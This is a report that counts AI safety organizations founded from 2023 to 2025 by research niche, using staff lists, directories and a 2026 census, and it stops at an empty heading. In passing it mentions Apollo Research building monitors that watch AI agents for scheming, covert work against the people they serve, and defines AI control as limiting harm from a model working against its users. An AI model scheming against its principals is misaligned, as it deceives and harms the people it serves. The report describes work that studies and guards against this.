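# Counting AI safety organizations by research niche, 2023 to 2025

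## What counts as an organization, a research niche and concentration

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harms range from people misusing a capable model, for instance to plan a biological attack, to a model pursuing goals its developers never intended. The field grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly afterwards, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 technical organizations. Many people who followed this growth came to believe that the new organizations were too alike, and that too many of them had chosen evaluations, red-teaming or interpretability. One can check this claim by counting, after deciding what to count.

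### Organizations and niches

In this report, an AI safety organization is a body with staff that works wholly or largely on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. A nonprofit research group with ten employees and no other business clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether to count the safety team of a company that mainly builds AI, a professor with six doctoral students, or a government institute that tests models, and only some counts include all three.

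A research niche is the kind of problem or method an organization mainly works on, but some organizations work on several. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, lists Google DeepMind's safety teams by subject, including interpretability, the automation of alignment research, evaluations and threat models, safeguards against misuse, and "amplified oversight", which means helping people supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. A single label for DeepMind would leave out most of this work. Small groups can also span niches. Apollo Research is best known for evaluations, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes it building monitors that watch AI agents for scheming, which means covertly working against the people they serve. An organization whose work falls into two or more niches is a hybrid,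 and anyone counting organizations by niche has to decide where to put it.

Evaluations, or evals, test what a model can do or tends to do, especially where this affects how dangerous it is. For example, Morgan State University, another grantee of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers), proposed to compare how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. The difference measures how much the AI adds to what people could already do. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) describes evals as "figuring out how trained models behave" and says they are arguably a useful input to safety work rather than safety work themselves.

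Red-teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* compares it to penetration testing, in which a software company pays outsiders to break into its own systems. Faculty AI, a British firm, won a grant from the same industry fund for automated red-teaming of biosecurity risks. In automated red-teaming, a program rather than a person tries one prompt after another to find ones that get past the safeguards.

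Interpretability explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside one of the company's Claude models that appeared when a text or picture was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model brought up the bridge in conversations about other things. They could not have found the pattern or its effect just by questioning the model.

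Evaluations and red-teaming are hard to separate, because a team that tries to break a model's safeguards and then reports how hard it was has done both.

### The call for more organizations in 2023

In 2023 the common complaint was that there were too few AI safety organizations. Marius Hobbhahn, who had just co-founded Apollo Research, argued this in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), though he admitted that a recent founder was bound to think so. He wrote that far more capable people were applying to safety organizations than those organizations could hire. He thought the applicants to Apollo's own unfinished hiring round could probably staff a handful of new groups.

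Hobbhahn estimated the ratio of talent to places at between 2 and 20. The low figure is roughly for people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of being hired, and the high figure is for those who could do so within half a year or less, given decent mentorship. He had no solid method, and the range was his impression from reading applications and seeing whom employers and training programmes turned away. He kept the underlying data private.

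His second argument was about scale. If making advanced AI safe is about as hard as the Manhattan Project (130,000 people) or the Apollo programme (400,000), then a field of 100 to 500 full-time staff needs to grow about a thousandfold. Existing organizations could perhaps grow tenfold every four years, but he wanted the field to grow tenfold every two and doubted that they could achieve this alone. He also saw little to lose in starting new organizations, since the staff of one that failed could move to another, and many of them would otherwise not have worked on safety.

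Critics told Hobbhahn that the field lacked good research agendas, not organizations. He answered that a new group does not need its own agenda at the start and can spend a year or so replicating other people's work, extending an existing agenda, or taking on projects that established organizations want to hand over. This is sensible advice for a junior team, but it also leads to clustering, because founders who follow it will begin where others already work. He named evals and interpretability as the obvious examples of research that already gets useful feedback from current models, and interpretability software as a product that venture capital might back.

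Funding for new organizations was less certain. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at the foundation Open Philanthropy who worked primarily on technical safety grants, replied in the comments that safety was a top priority for the foundation and that it meant to spend more. But she warned that readers who started an organization because of the post would not necessarily find it easy to raise money there. She had begun making grants in November 2022 and had spent her first months on applicants, mostly academics, who had lost their funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. She had put off open calls for proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications. The foundation also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for giving the same person, for example, a career grant, because seed funding for young founders had often led to complications.

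So in 2023 a founder needed the attention of very few people, and what those people found easy to assess may have shaped which organizations were founded. This is conjecture, since Cotra's reply does not mention any preference among niches. The foundation has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and more than $1 billion expected for 2026. The foundation's staff now seek out founders for organizations they think should exist, but they are still short of people to assess grants.

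Around the time of Hobbhahn's post, when there were hardly any evaluation teams, readers of the forum LessWrong were also asking what would happen if several competed for the same few clients. If governments required a certificate before a company could train or release a large model, companies might favour the most lenient evaluator, which would lower standards. Others replied that a single evaluator was unlikely to last and undesirable, and that competition could improve the methods if the incentives were right. One suggestion was to test evaluators by secretly giving them models with planted flaws.

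### The claim and who needs the answer

We test the claim that organizations founded between 2023 and 2025 were concentrated in a few niches, mainly evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability.

Founders want to know how crowded each niche is because they are choosing what to build, and the advice they get conflicts. In *AI safety needs startups*, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, suggests interpretability tools, evaluation infrastructure and red-teaming as a service, all niches that others call full. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, asks for people to take on "critical, basic problems that no one owns".

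Funders have to decide which organization to seed next. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a recruiting notice by the head of a funder's AI governance team, describes headhunting founders to fill the most important gaps in the field, which requires knowing where the gaps are. An Effective Altruism Forum user wanted the same information in *Mapping AI safety orgs to threat models*, and asked whether anyone had matched organizations to the ways AI might go wrong. Similarly, a job seeker about to spend a year learning interpretability would want to know how many employers will need that skill and how many other people are learning it.

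"Concentrated" can mean that a few niches hold most of the organizations, staff, money or published papers, and different readers need different measures. A job seeker cares about staff. A funder worried about duplicating other funders cares about money, which grant records show in part. Counting papers captures work at universities and companies that a list of organizations would miss, but leaves out unpublished work, such as confidential tests of an unreleased model. The four measures can easily give different results, since one government institute may employ more people than a dozen start-ups.

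### A number for concentration

Economists measure the concentration of a market by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. The same sum works for niches. If niche *i* holds a share *s*ᵢ of whatever one is counting, the index is

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index H equals 1 when everything is in one niche and 1/*n* when *n* niches have equal shares. Its inverse, 1/H, is easier to interpret because it is the "effective number" of niches, or how many equal-sized niches would give the same index.

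Take an invented field of ten organizations with 100 staff.

| Niche | Organizations | Share | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 4 | 0.40 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Interpretability | 3 | 0.30 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Oversight | 2 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Theory | 1 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Index (H) | | 0.30 | | 0.525 |
| Effective number (1/H) | | 3.3 | | 1.9 |

This field is fairly well spread when measured by organizations, with 3.3 effective niches out of a possible 4, but it has fewer than two when measured by staff.

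Suppose a second person sorts the same ten organizations but moves two of the four evaluators into a new category for red-teamers. The shares become 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the index drops from 0.30 to 0.22, and the effective number rises from 3.3 to 4.5, even though the organizations have not changed. Splitting a category always lowers the index. If a niche with share *a* + *b* splits into parts *a* and *b*, the index falls by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. The index would be 0.1 if each of the ten organizations had its own niche, and 1 if they were all filed under "technical safety". An index therefore means little without its list of categories, and two indices are comparable only if they use the same categories.

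When there are few organizations, a single doubtful label also matters. Reclassifying the one theory group under evaluations lowers the effective number from 3.3 to 2.6.

The index also doesn't show which niches are largest. A field concentrated in theory would score the same as one equally concentrated in evaluations, so the claim about newcomers also needs the combined share of new organizations in the niches it names. The natural comparison is the same share among organizations that started before 2023, with the same person sorting both groups into the same categories. If the older organizations were just as concentrated in those niches, the newcomers have only continued the existing pattern.

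### Concentration and crowding

A niche is crowded when one more organization would add less there than it would elsewhere. Judging this requires knowing how much work the niche needs and how much that work is worth, which a count of organizations doesn't show. Even if an accurate count found that half of all new organizations work on evaluations, that may be too few if the job is very large. Three teams may be too many if only a few companies have models worth testing and one team could test them all, so a niche can be crowded even when it has little effect on the index.

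A niche can receive most of one funder's money and still need more work, as evaluations illustrate. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) classed 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants that year as evaluations and benchmarking, and its author worried that the field would learn exactly when dangerous systems emerge without being any better able to stop them. Yet in a later call for proposals, Open Philanthropy judged that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected of them. It offered grants of roughly $0.2 million to $5 million and welcomed applicants who wanted to start new organizations. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, likewise describes three of its grants as filling "urgent gaps" in evaluation infrastructure. Both funders had chosen to back evaluations, so one would expect them to see a need, but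 their view is compatible with the 68% figure.

Expert opinion also does not settle whether concentration is a mistake. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on interviews with 17 people in the field, who were most excited about mechanistic interpretability (the detailed study of a model's internal parts), evaluations that treat the model as a black box, and governance research. If they were right, a concentration of organizations in the first two areas is roughly what a well-run field would produce. But founders and experts may simply be following the same fashion, in which case the interviews help explain why too many organizations chose those areas.

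The disagreement was still open in late 2025. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that many existing agendas, including interpretability, could productively absorb more people. One commenter replied that newcomers tend to drift from the right problem to an easier and ultimately useless one, and that MATS itself had done the same. Even if the two agreed on how many organizations work in each niche, they could still disagree about which niche the next one should work in.

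## A named list of organizations with staff estimates

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated the size of the AI safety field by listing its organizations and roughly how many people each employs. His second list, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, gives each organization's founding year, category and estimated number of staff. He made it to measure the field's growth, but it can also be used to check which niches the organizations founded between 2023 and 2025 chose.

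### How McAleese made his estimates

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese named 21 technical organizations and research groups and added a row for about 80 people who belonged to none of them, such as independent researchers and doctoral students. He put policy and governance groups on a separate list. For staff numbers, he most trusted web pages that listed an organization's researchers, followed by people who worked there, author counts from its publications, and finally LinkedIn.

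He gave each organization an estimate, a range and a confidence level. Anthropic, for example, got 15 safety researchers, with a range of 5 to 40 and low confidence. His total for technical researchers was 277, with a range of 99 to 558. He got this range by adding up all the low figures and all the high ones, which makes it too wide unless nearly all his estimates were too high or nearly all were too low. After readers corrected individual entries, he removed two organizations that had no full-time researchers and lowered his estimate for the research group Epoch AI from 10 people to 4.

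The 2025 list is longer and its figures are rougher. McAleese found organizations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and visited their websites. Ryan Kidd of MATS also gave him data. To estimate staff, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an "intuitive guess". For companies such as Google DeepMind, he worked partly from their research agendas and publications, and tried to count only teams that work on safety full-time. He gave each organization one number with no range. Nine of the 30 organizations founded since 2023 are listed with exactly three FTEs, which suggests how approximate the small figures are.

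### Growth since 2022

The 2025 analysis lists 70 technical organizations with an estimated 600 FTEs in total. McAleese fitted exponential curves to the data from 2010 to 2025 and found that the number of organizations had grown by 24% a year and the number of FTEs by 21%. At those rates, both double every three to four years.

The totals differ between versions of the table. A reader noticed that McAleese had listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. He replaced the two rows with one of 30 FTEs, and the stated total fell from 645 to 629. The total excluding the three organizations that closed in 2024 fell from 620 to 604. He still counts 70 organizations, 67 of them active, but the corrected table lists 69, 66 of them active. The old totals of 70 and 645 also remain at the foot of the table.

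The growth rate for staff has a bigger problem, because McAleese assumed that every organization had always been its present size. He counted Google DeepMind, for example, as having 30 safety staff from 2010 onwards. This inflates the early totals and makes later growth look slower. His model gave about 50 people for 2015, but a reader who remembered the field then thought it had at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. In 2022 he had instead assumed that each organization grew steadily from its founding, and had found growth of 28% a year. Because the method changed, the drop from 28% to 21% is not evidence that the field slowed down.

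Another reader pointed out that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising. In 2022 he had estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but the new analysis put that number at over 100. The reader argued that if McAleese kept finding people who had been in the field for years, he was probably missing many now, and the true 2025 figure might be 50–100% higher. McAleese replied that he had added organizations but had also changed his assumption about how they grow.

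The changed assumption about growth is enough to explain the difference for 2016. The 2025 table implies 108 FTEs that year if every organization was already its present size, but only about 33 if each grew evenly from one person. The reader's objection has some merit for later years, because the 2025 list contains 39 organizations founded before 2023, nearly twice the 21 that McAleese named in 2022.

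This also makes his forecasts hard to judge. The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he later counted. But the model's curve passed through only about 200 researchers in 2022, although his estimate for that year was 277. Starting from 277, growth of 28% a year would have given 581, much closer to the later count. That match is partly luck, because the 277 included the roughly 80 unaffiliated people and the 2025 list leaves nearly all of them out. He also expected the number of organizations to double from 20 to 40 by 2029, but his later list shows that there were already 39 in 2022.

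### The organizations founded from 2023 to 2025

This report's following recount sorts the 69 rows of the corrected table by founding year and keeps McAleese's categories. Thirty organizations were founded from 2023 to 2025, and they have 243 of the 629 FTEs.

| Category | Founded 2023–2025 | FTEs | Founded before 2023 | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 7 | 65 | 3 | 57 |
| LLM safety | 6 | 20 | 9 | 67 |
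| AI security | 4 | 18 | 1 | 3 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscellaneous technical research | 2 | 20 | 14 | 180 |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| Interdisciplinary | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| AI control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 0 | 0 | 3 | 29 |
| Categories with one organization in all | 4 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | **30** | **243** | **39** | **386** |
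| Index (H) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Effective number (1/H) | 7.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

LLM safety is work on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. AI control means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its users. The seven categories with one organization each, such as value learning and AI forecasting, share a line in the table but count separately in the index.

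The new organizations were much more likely than the older ones to work on evaluations or interpretability. These two categories account for 10 of the 30 new organizations and 165 of their 243 FTEs (68%), compared with 3 of the 39 older organizations and 15% of their FTEs. Most of that 15% is Anthropic, which McAleese filed under interpretability with 40 FTEs.

McAleese has no category for red-teaming. The closest is AI security, which includes Gray Swan AI and Palisade Research. Together with all of AI security, the other two categories contain 14 of the 30 newer organizations and 75% of that group's FTEs, compared with 4 of the 39 older organizations and 16% of their FTEs.

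The index for the newcomers is the sum of the squared shares described earlier. Counting organizations,

H = (7² + 6² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 8 × 1²) / 30² = 122/900 ≈ 0.14

and counting FTEs it is 15,415/243² ≈ 0.26. The two differ because the new organizations vary so much in size. Half of them have three FTEs or fewer. The five largest are the UK's AI Security Institute (50), the evaluator METR (31), the interpretability company Goodfire (29), Apollo Research (19) and Transluce (15), which McAleese also files under interpretability. All five are in evaluations or interpretability, and together they have 59% of the new staff. The three evaluators are a tenth of the organizations but 41% of the FTEs, and the square of that share makes up nearly two thirds of the FTE index.

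The older organizations have a higher concentration index than the newer ones, at 0.20 against 0.14 by organizations and 0.28 against 0.26 by FTEs. This is mostly because the miscellaneous category holds 14 of the older organizations and only 2 of the newer ones. McAleese used that category for oversight, robustness, jailbreaks and groups that cover several areas, so its members don't all do the same work. If each miscellaneous organization had its own category, the older group's index by organizations would fall to 0.08, while the newer group's would barely change.

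The miscellaneous category also weakens the comparison of shares, since some of the older organizations in it, such as Google DeepMind, surely do evaluations or interpretability. Google DeepMind does both. If all 180 miscellaneous FTEs at older organizations worked in those two niches, the older group's share of staff there would be 61%, still below the newcomers' 68%. But its share of organizations would be 44%, above the newcomers' 33%. The evidence that newcomers differ from older organizations is therefore stronger for staff than for the number of organizations, though reclassifying newcomers as well could change this.

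McAleese writes that the three largest categories, by both organizations and FTEs, are miscellaneous research, LLM safety and interpretability. That is right for organizations (16, 15 and 10 over all years), but in his table evaluations rank third by FTEs, with 100, behind miscellaneous research (200) and interpretability (122) and ahead of LLM safety (87).

The niches also grew at different times. All three evaluators date from 2023. Of the seven interpretability groups, one dates from 2023 and six from 2024. The list gives no evidence that founders were still starting evaluation groups in 2025, though it was made in September and could easily have missed the newest ones.

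The FTE figures also depend heavily on a few staff estimates. The AI Security Institute has half of the evaluation FTEs, and sources disagree on how many staff the evaluation organizations have. The institute is also a government body, so its size is little evidence of what private founders chose. Without it, evaluations and interpretability make up 60% of the new FTEs, and the FTE index falls from 0.26 to 0.21.

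### Errors in the founding dates

McAleese dates METR to 2023, when it became a separate organization. Before that it was ARC Evals, a project at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, which has its own row in the table with a founding date of 2021. METR announced the split in September 2023 and took its current name that December. It later called 2023 its "first full year of operation", so the work must have begun in 2022.

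Either date is defensible, 2023 for counting new legal entities and 2022 for identifying when people chose to work on evaluations. With 2022, evaluations and interpretability account for 63% of FTEs at the newer organizations and 21% at the older ones, a gap that is narrower than with 2023 but still large.

McAleese seems to make the opposite error with Truthful AI, Owain Evans's research group, by dating it too early. The list puts its founding in 2016 and files it under LLM safety with three FTEs. But the foundation Good Ventures describes a grant of about $1.65 million, recommended by Open Philanthropy, to support it as a "new AI safety research group" that would evaluate whether models have dangerous capabilities. That description is hard to reconcile with a 2016 founding. If Truthful AI was founded in 2023 or later, counting it as an evaluator and moving METR back to 2022 again gives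 three new evaluators among 30 new organizations, but they have 72 FTEs instead of 100.

A third founding date is wrong according to McAleese's own records. The 2025 table gives 2023 as the founding year of ACS, a Prague group that studies complex systems, but *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* already listed it with two researchers in 2022. Correcting the date hardly affects the result because ACS has only five FTEs and is classified as interdisciplinary.

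The data for 2025 are also incomplete. The table lists 10 organizations founded in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 5 in 2025. When a reader suggested that growth was levelling off, McAleese answered that it was still only September. The 2025 count is probably also low because new organizations take time to become known. McAleese's 2022 analysis listed six organizations founded in 2022, while his 2025 list has 14 founded in 2022. Some of the additions are university groups he had previously left out, but a later list would probably still include more organizations founded in 2024 and 2025.

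### Who is missing and who is overcounted

The main objection to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He said McAleese had counted people at AI safety organizations and left out many who work on safety at places that don't describe themselves that way, especially universities. He expected the people left out to outnumber the employees of safety organizations who do other work. McAleese agreed and gave the example of an AI researcher who splits their time between ordinary model testing and new alignment methods, whom his list would miss. He said he might add an "other" category. The CHAI researcher replied that people with split roles were only part of the problem, because others work almost entirely on safety without using the label.

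The omission affects the claim about niches only if the missing academics work on different things from the people on the list. They may well do so, because self-described AI safety organizations often depend on the same few funders and training programmes, while a university professor can get money elsewhere. But nobody in the discussion said what the missing academics work on, so the list can't settle the question.

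The same researcher said that many Chinese groups were missing from the technical list, including some that explicitly work on AI safety, and linked to one in Beijing. The technical table has one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. McAleese asked readers to send him any organizations he had missed. Another reader thought dozens more did at least some safety work and named several. McAleese said he had not come across them and would work on adding them.

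He also seems to have undercounted staff at organizations he did include. The table lists 10 FTEs at CHAI, but the researcher who worked there estimated 18, and McAleese's own 2022 figure was 25. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table. Others were surprised by how few people he had counted at DeepMind and Anthropic. McAleese accepted that his estimates might be too low, since both companies were growing fast and many staff may work on safety only part of the time. These corrections mostly concern organizations founded before 2023, so they would reduce the newcomers' share of the whole field without changing how the newcomers divide among niches.

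Start-ups missing from McAleese's table could change that division. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd named six venture-backed AI security companies that he said had launched in 2025: AISLE, Theorem, Virtue AI, Lucid Computing, TamperSec and Ulyssean. Only Virtue AI is in the table, which dates it to 2024. If the other five belong there and all count as AI security, that category rises from four new organizations to nine and overtakes interpretability as the most common niche among new organizations. The evaluators would still have far more staff unless these companies are unusually large.

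In a comment under the same post, Kidd estimated that about 150 organizations promote AI safety. McAleese's technical and non-technical lists together name 108, counting the six that appear on both only once. Kidd did not say how he reached his figure or what he included, so the difference is only a rough indication of how many organizations McAleese missed.

Overcounting mostly affects broad institutes. The non-technical list gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. A reader who works there said that it covers many topics in ethics, governance and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of highly advanced AI. That would be about six FTEs. He expected the same problem at other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese said he had guessed what fraction of each organization's staff worked on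 safety and might have guessed too high. Readers had raised the same objection in 2022, when McAleese cut his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre from 10 to 4.

### Policy, governance and advocacy

McAleese's non-technical list covers policy, governance and advocacy. He reports 49 organizations and 500 FTEs, but the published table has 45 rows and 489 FTEs. He estimates growth of about 30% a year from a straight-line fit, although linear growth means the percentage rate falls each year. He also notes that the number of researchers using the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Twenty of the 45 organizations are listed as founded from 2023 to 2025, and they have 195 FTEs in total. Eight of them are in governance, with 111 FTEs, including 50 at the European AI Office and 25 at the UK's AI Security Institute, which is also on the technical list.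 Six are in advocacy, with 46 FTEs. One of the six is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000. The technical list marks it as closed in 2024 and the non-technical list marks it as founded that year, so its change of direction is counted as a new organization. Across both lists, evaluations and interpretability account for 10 of the 50 new entries and 38% of the new FTEs, compared with 68% of the new FTEs on the technical list alone.

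## Directories and a 2026 census of the whole field

McAleese compiled his list mostly alone, and readers soon named organizations he had not heard of. A public directory should miss fewer, because many people can add to it. But directories are meant to help newcomers navigate the field, so they also list many things that are not organizations.

### The AISafety.com map

One widely used directory is an illustrated map of the field published online in 2023. Its maker, Hamish, who posts on LessWrong as hamish doodles, called it a "reasonably comprehensive list" of organizations, people and resources. It covered research organizations, funders and training programmes, as well as blogs, podcasts and YouTube channels. The entries came from an open spreadsheet, and anyone could suggest changes by commenting on it, filling in a form or posting in a chat channel. Nonlinear, a nonprofit that supports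 AI safety projects, paid for the map through a bounty. When a reader asked about future funding, Hamish knew of no plans.

The map later moved to AISafety.com, which *AISafety.com Resources for AI Safety* describes as a "list-of-lists". Volunteers built much of the site, and one of its founders paid costs out of his own pocket. A directory made this way probably best covers the organizations its volunteers and readers already know. It could easily miss a university lab that never calls its work AI safety, a gap readers also found in McAleese's list. The number of entries can also rise simply because volunteers had more time that year.

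In April 2025, Bryce Robertson announced a redesigned map in *Map of AI Safety v2*. The map sorts entries into 16 categories, repeats them in a searchable list, and has a "graveyard" for discontinued projects. Robertson had turned the first map's data into a deck of flashcards covering 167 organizations, projects and programmes then active.

By 25 March 2026 the map had 312 active entries. Many have more than one category, so the table below shows how many entries list each category first and how many list it at all.

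| Category | Listed first | Listed at all |
|---|---|---|
| Training and education | 40 | 44 |
| Empirical research | 34 | 47 |
| Funding | 33 | 36 |
| Governance | 31 | 45 |
| Research support | 25 | 27 |
| Conceptual research | 23 | 27 |
| Blog | 20 | 20 |
| Strategy | 19 | 29 |
| Advocacy | 16 | 23 |
| Resource | 15 | 15 |
| Career support | 12 | 15 |
| Video | 12 | 13 |
| Capabilities research | 9 | 12 |
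| Newsletter | 9 | 10 |
| Forecasting | 8 | 9 |
| Podcast | 6 | 7 |
| **Total** | **312** | **379** |

Capabilities research means making AI more powerful, and the companies that build the leading models are in that category. Research support includes shared offices, incubators and firms that handle administration for other groups.

The rise from 167 to 312 does not measure the field's growth. The flashcards may have left out types of entries that the later map includes, and volunteers may have added old organizations along with new ones.

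The 312 entries also include some that aren't organizations, and some organizations appear more than once. Blogs, newsletters, podcasts, video channels and resources make up 62 of the entries. The other 250 include individual researchers, such as Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, and a written guide to careers in alignment. Robertson's flashcards also have an entry. The Center on Long-Term Risk has separate entries for its research, its fund and its fellowship, and AISafety.com has six entries on its own map.

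### Why the map cannot count niches

Most of the map's categories describe an organization's function in the field, such as research, training or funding, and don't show which technical problem a research group works on. The empirical research category, for example, includes the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Redwood Research, which works on AI control. The governance category includes the UK's AI Security Institute, which has half of the evaluation staff on McAleese's list, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although both evaluate models.

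The one-line descriptions help a little. Of the 47 entries with empirical research among their categories, five have descriptions that mention evaluations and six have descriptions that mention interpretability. Apollo Research's mentions both, so the total is ten entries, or 21%. This surely undercounts the groups working in these two areas. The description of Transluce, which McAleese files under interpretability, refers only to tools for understanding and analysing AI systems. Palisade Research's describes work on what AI can do in cyberattacks but doesn't use the word "evaluation". To get a reliable figure, someone would have to label each group by looking at its work, and would still have to decide how to classify hybrids.

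The map also gives no founding years, so it can't separate the organizations founded from 2023 to 2025 from the rest.

A smaller directory, Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations*, lists 117 organizations in 16 countries. It does give founding years, and it names evaluations as one of the areas it covers. Researchers could in principle use it to compare newer groups with older ones, but its standard for inclusion is loose. It includes a French company founded in 2023 only because a user asked for it, with a note that good sources do not confirm any safety mission. It also counts the AISafety.com map as an organization, though the map's entry, *AI Safety Map (AISafety.com)*, describes it as a resource that does no safety work itself.

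The categories also depend on what people happen to notice. In 2023 Hamish's map had a companion for policy work, the *Interactive AI Governance Map*, which readers could also correct through a spreadsheet. One reader thought it would soon need a section for grassroots advocacy groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for governments to pause AI development. The main map now has an advocacy category with 23 entries, including PauseAI.

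### The census for MATS Research

In spring 2026 MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, paid an independent contractor to find every organization working on AI safety, whether through research, policy, training or other means. The contractor also had to find or estimate each one's headcount and annual spending, and worked for several weeks, almost entirely from public information.

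The contractor expected MATS to publish the results in a formal report later in the year, but MATS does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026. The contractor's own commentary, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), is public, but MATS has not endorsed it. The commentary gives no total for organizations, staff or spending, and no breakdown by niche, so it can't be used to confirm or refute the claim that newcomers crowded into evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability. It does show in detail how such a count can go wrong.

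Headcount and spending are worth collecting because organizations that each count as one entry on the AISafety.com map can differ greatly in size. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, has 34 employees and probably spends more than $20 million a year. The Buddhism & AI Initiative has four members and seed funding that is probably in six figures. A count of entries would also miss changes within an organization. According to the map's note on OpenAI, roughly half of the company's safety researchers left during 2024.

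### People and money counted more than once

While collecting names, the contractor kept finding the same people at different organizations. Nick Fitz, for example, was listed in a senior position at four: Lucid Computing, Seldon Labs, Andon Labs and Workshop Labs. This was because Fitz had long funded safety organizations, and funders often get leadership or advisory roles in the groups they support. Anyone who adds up the names on team pages will count Fitz four times.

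Listing the same person on several team pages inflates headcounts, especially among small organizations, but doesn't change the number of organizations. If four start-ups each list three people, one of whom works for all four, their team pages show 12 names but only nine people. Headcounts can also be too low because they miss freelancers, who may do months of paid work on AI safety without appearing on any team page. The contractor mentioned being one of these freelancers.

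Money is harder to count because it passes through several organizations. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps Coefficient Giving administer grants, manages research expenses for 26 groups, and pays living stipends to some researchers. If a funder sends $1 million through an administrator like this to a university lab, which spends it, adding up the annual spending of all three gives $3 million. Counting only the lab's spending gives the correct $1 million, but leaving out all funders and administrators would omit the stipends that the administrator pays to researchers outside any listed group. The initiative also supports work on existential risks other than AI, so counting its whole budget would make the total too high.

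### Organizations that work partly on AI

Non-Trivial runs an online programme in which young people aged 14 to 20 research pressing problems, including AI, climate change, global health and biosecurity. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*, an estimated 10–25% of Non-Trivial's money and effort goes to people working on AI risk. Counting all its staff would overstate its contribution by a factor of four to ten, while leaving it out would slightly understate the total.

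For an organization that works only partly on AI safety, the obvious way to estimate FTEs and spending is to count a fraction of its staff, as McAleese did for broad institutes. This is less satisfying for counting organizations, since it is odd to count a fifth of a scholarship programme. Non-Trivial has a full entry on the map under training and education. The contractor expected such cases to become far more common as concern about AI spreads.

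Deciding where the field ends raises the same difficulty. The contractor came across the Human Line Project, which collects accounts of "AI psychosis" (mental health crises linked to chatbots), and the Windfall Trust, which studies how to spread AI's economic benefits widely. Whether these are AI safety organizations depends on which harms the term covers. Including them raises the total and so lowers the share of every technical niche, such as evaluations and interpretability.

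### Websites without activity and companies without disclosure

The contractor found many websites that only explained the importance of AI safety, asked readers to act and gave contact details. Including these groups raises the number of organizations but adds almost nothing to total staff or spending. The contractor's example was Legal Safety Lab, which the map lists under advocacy. The contractor had since heard that it might be working quietly, so a bare website is weak evidence that an organization is dormant.

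Deleting every entry that looks thin would create the opposite error by removing real organizations. The Alliance for Secure AI Action also looked thin to the contractor at first, with calls to action and republished news, but it has nine staff and in 2025 launched an advertising campaign that it said cost six figures. Requiring organizations to have employees would also remove the China AI Safety & Development Association, which represents China in international discussions about AI. It has no staff and almost no budget because it is a network of existing institutions. Omitting it would slightly lower the count of organizations. A staff count that credited it with its members' employees would count those people twice.

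Some companies with plenty of staff disclose almost nothing. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion and employed an estimated 50 people. The only public output the contractor could find was a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants. Counting all 50 as safety staff because safety is the company's stated purpose may make the total much too high, while counting none because there is no published research may make it too low.

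One such decision could noticeably change the result for newcomers. Adding 50 FTEs to McAleese's technical list in any niche other than evaluations and interpretability would lower those two niches' share of newcomers' staff from 68% to 56%. Nobody outside Safe Superintelligence can say with much confidence which niche its staff belong in.

The contractor also concluded that xAI and DeepSeek, two companies that build large models, have essentially no safety teams. That may be right, but a search of public information can't distinguish a company with no safety staff from one that doesn't mention them. If either company does have safety staff, recording zero for it makes the total too low.

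### Closed organizations

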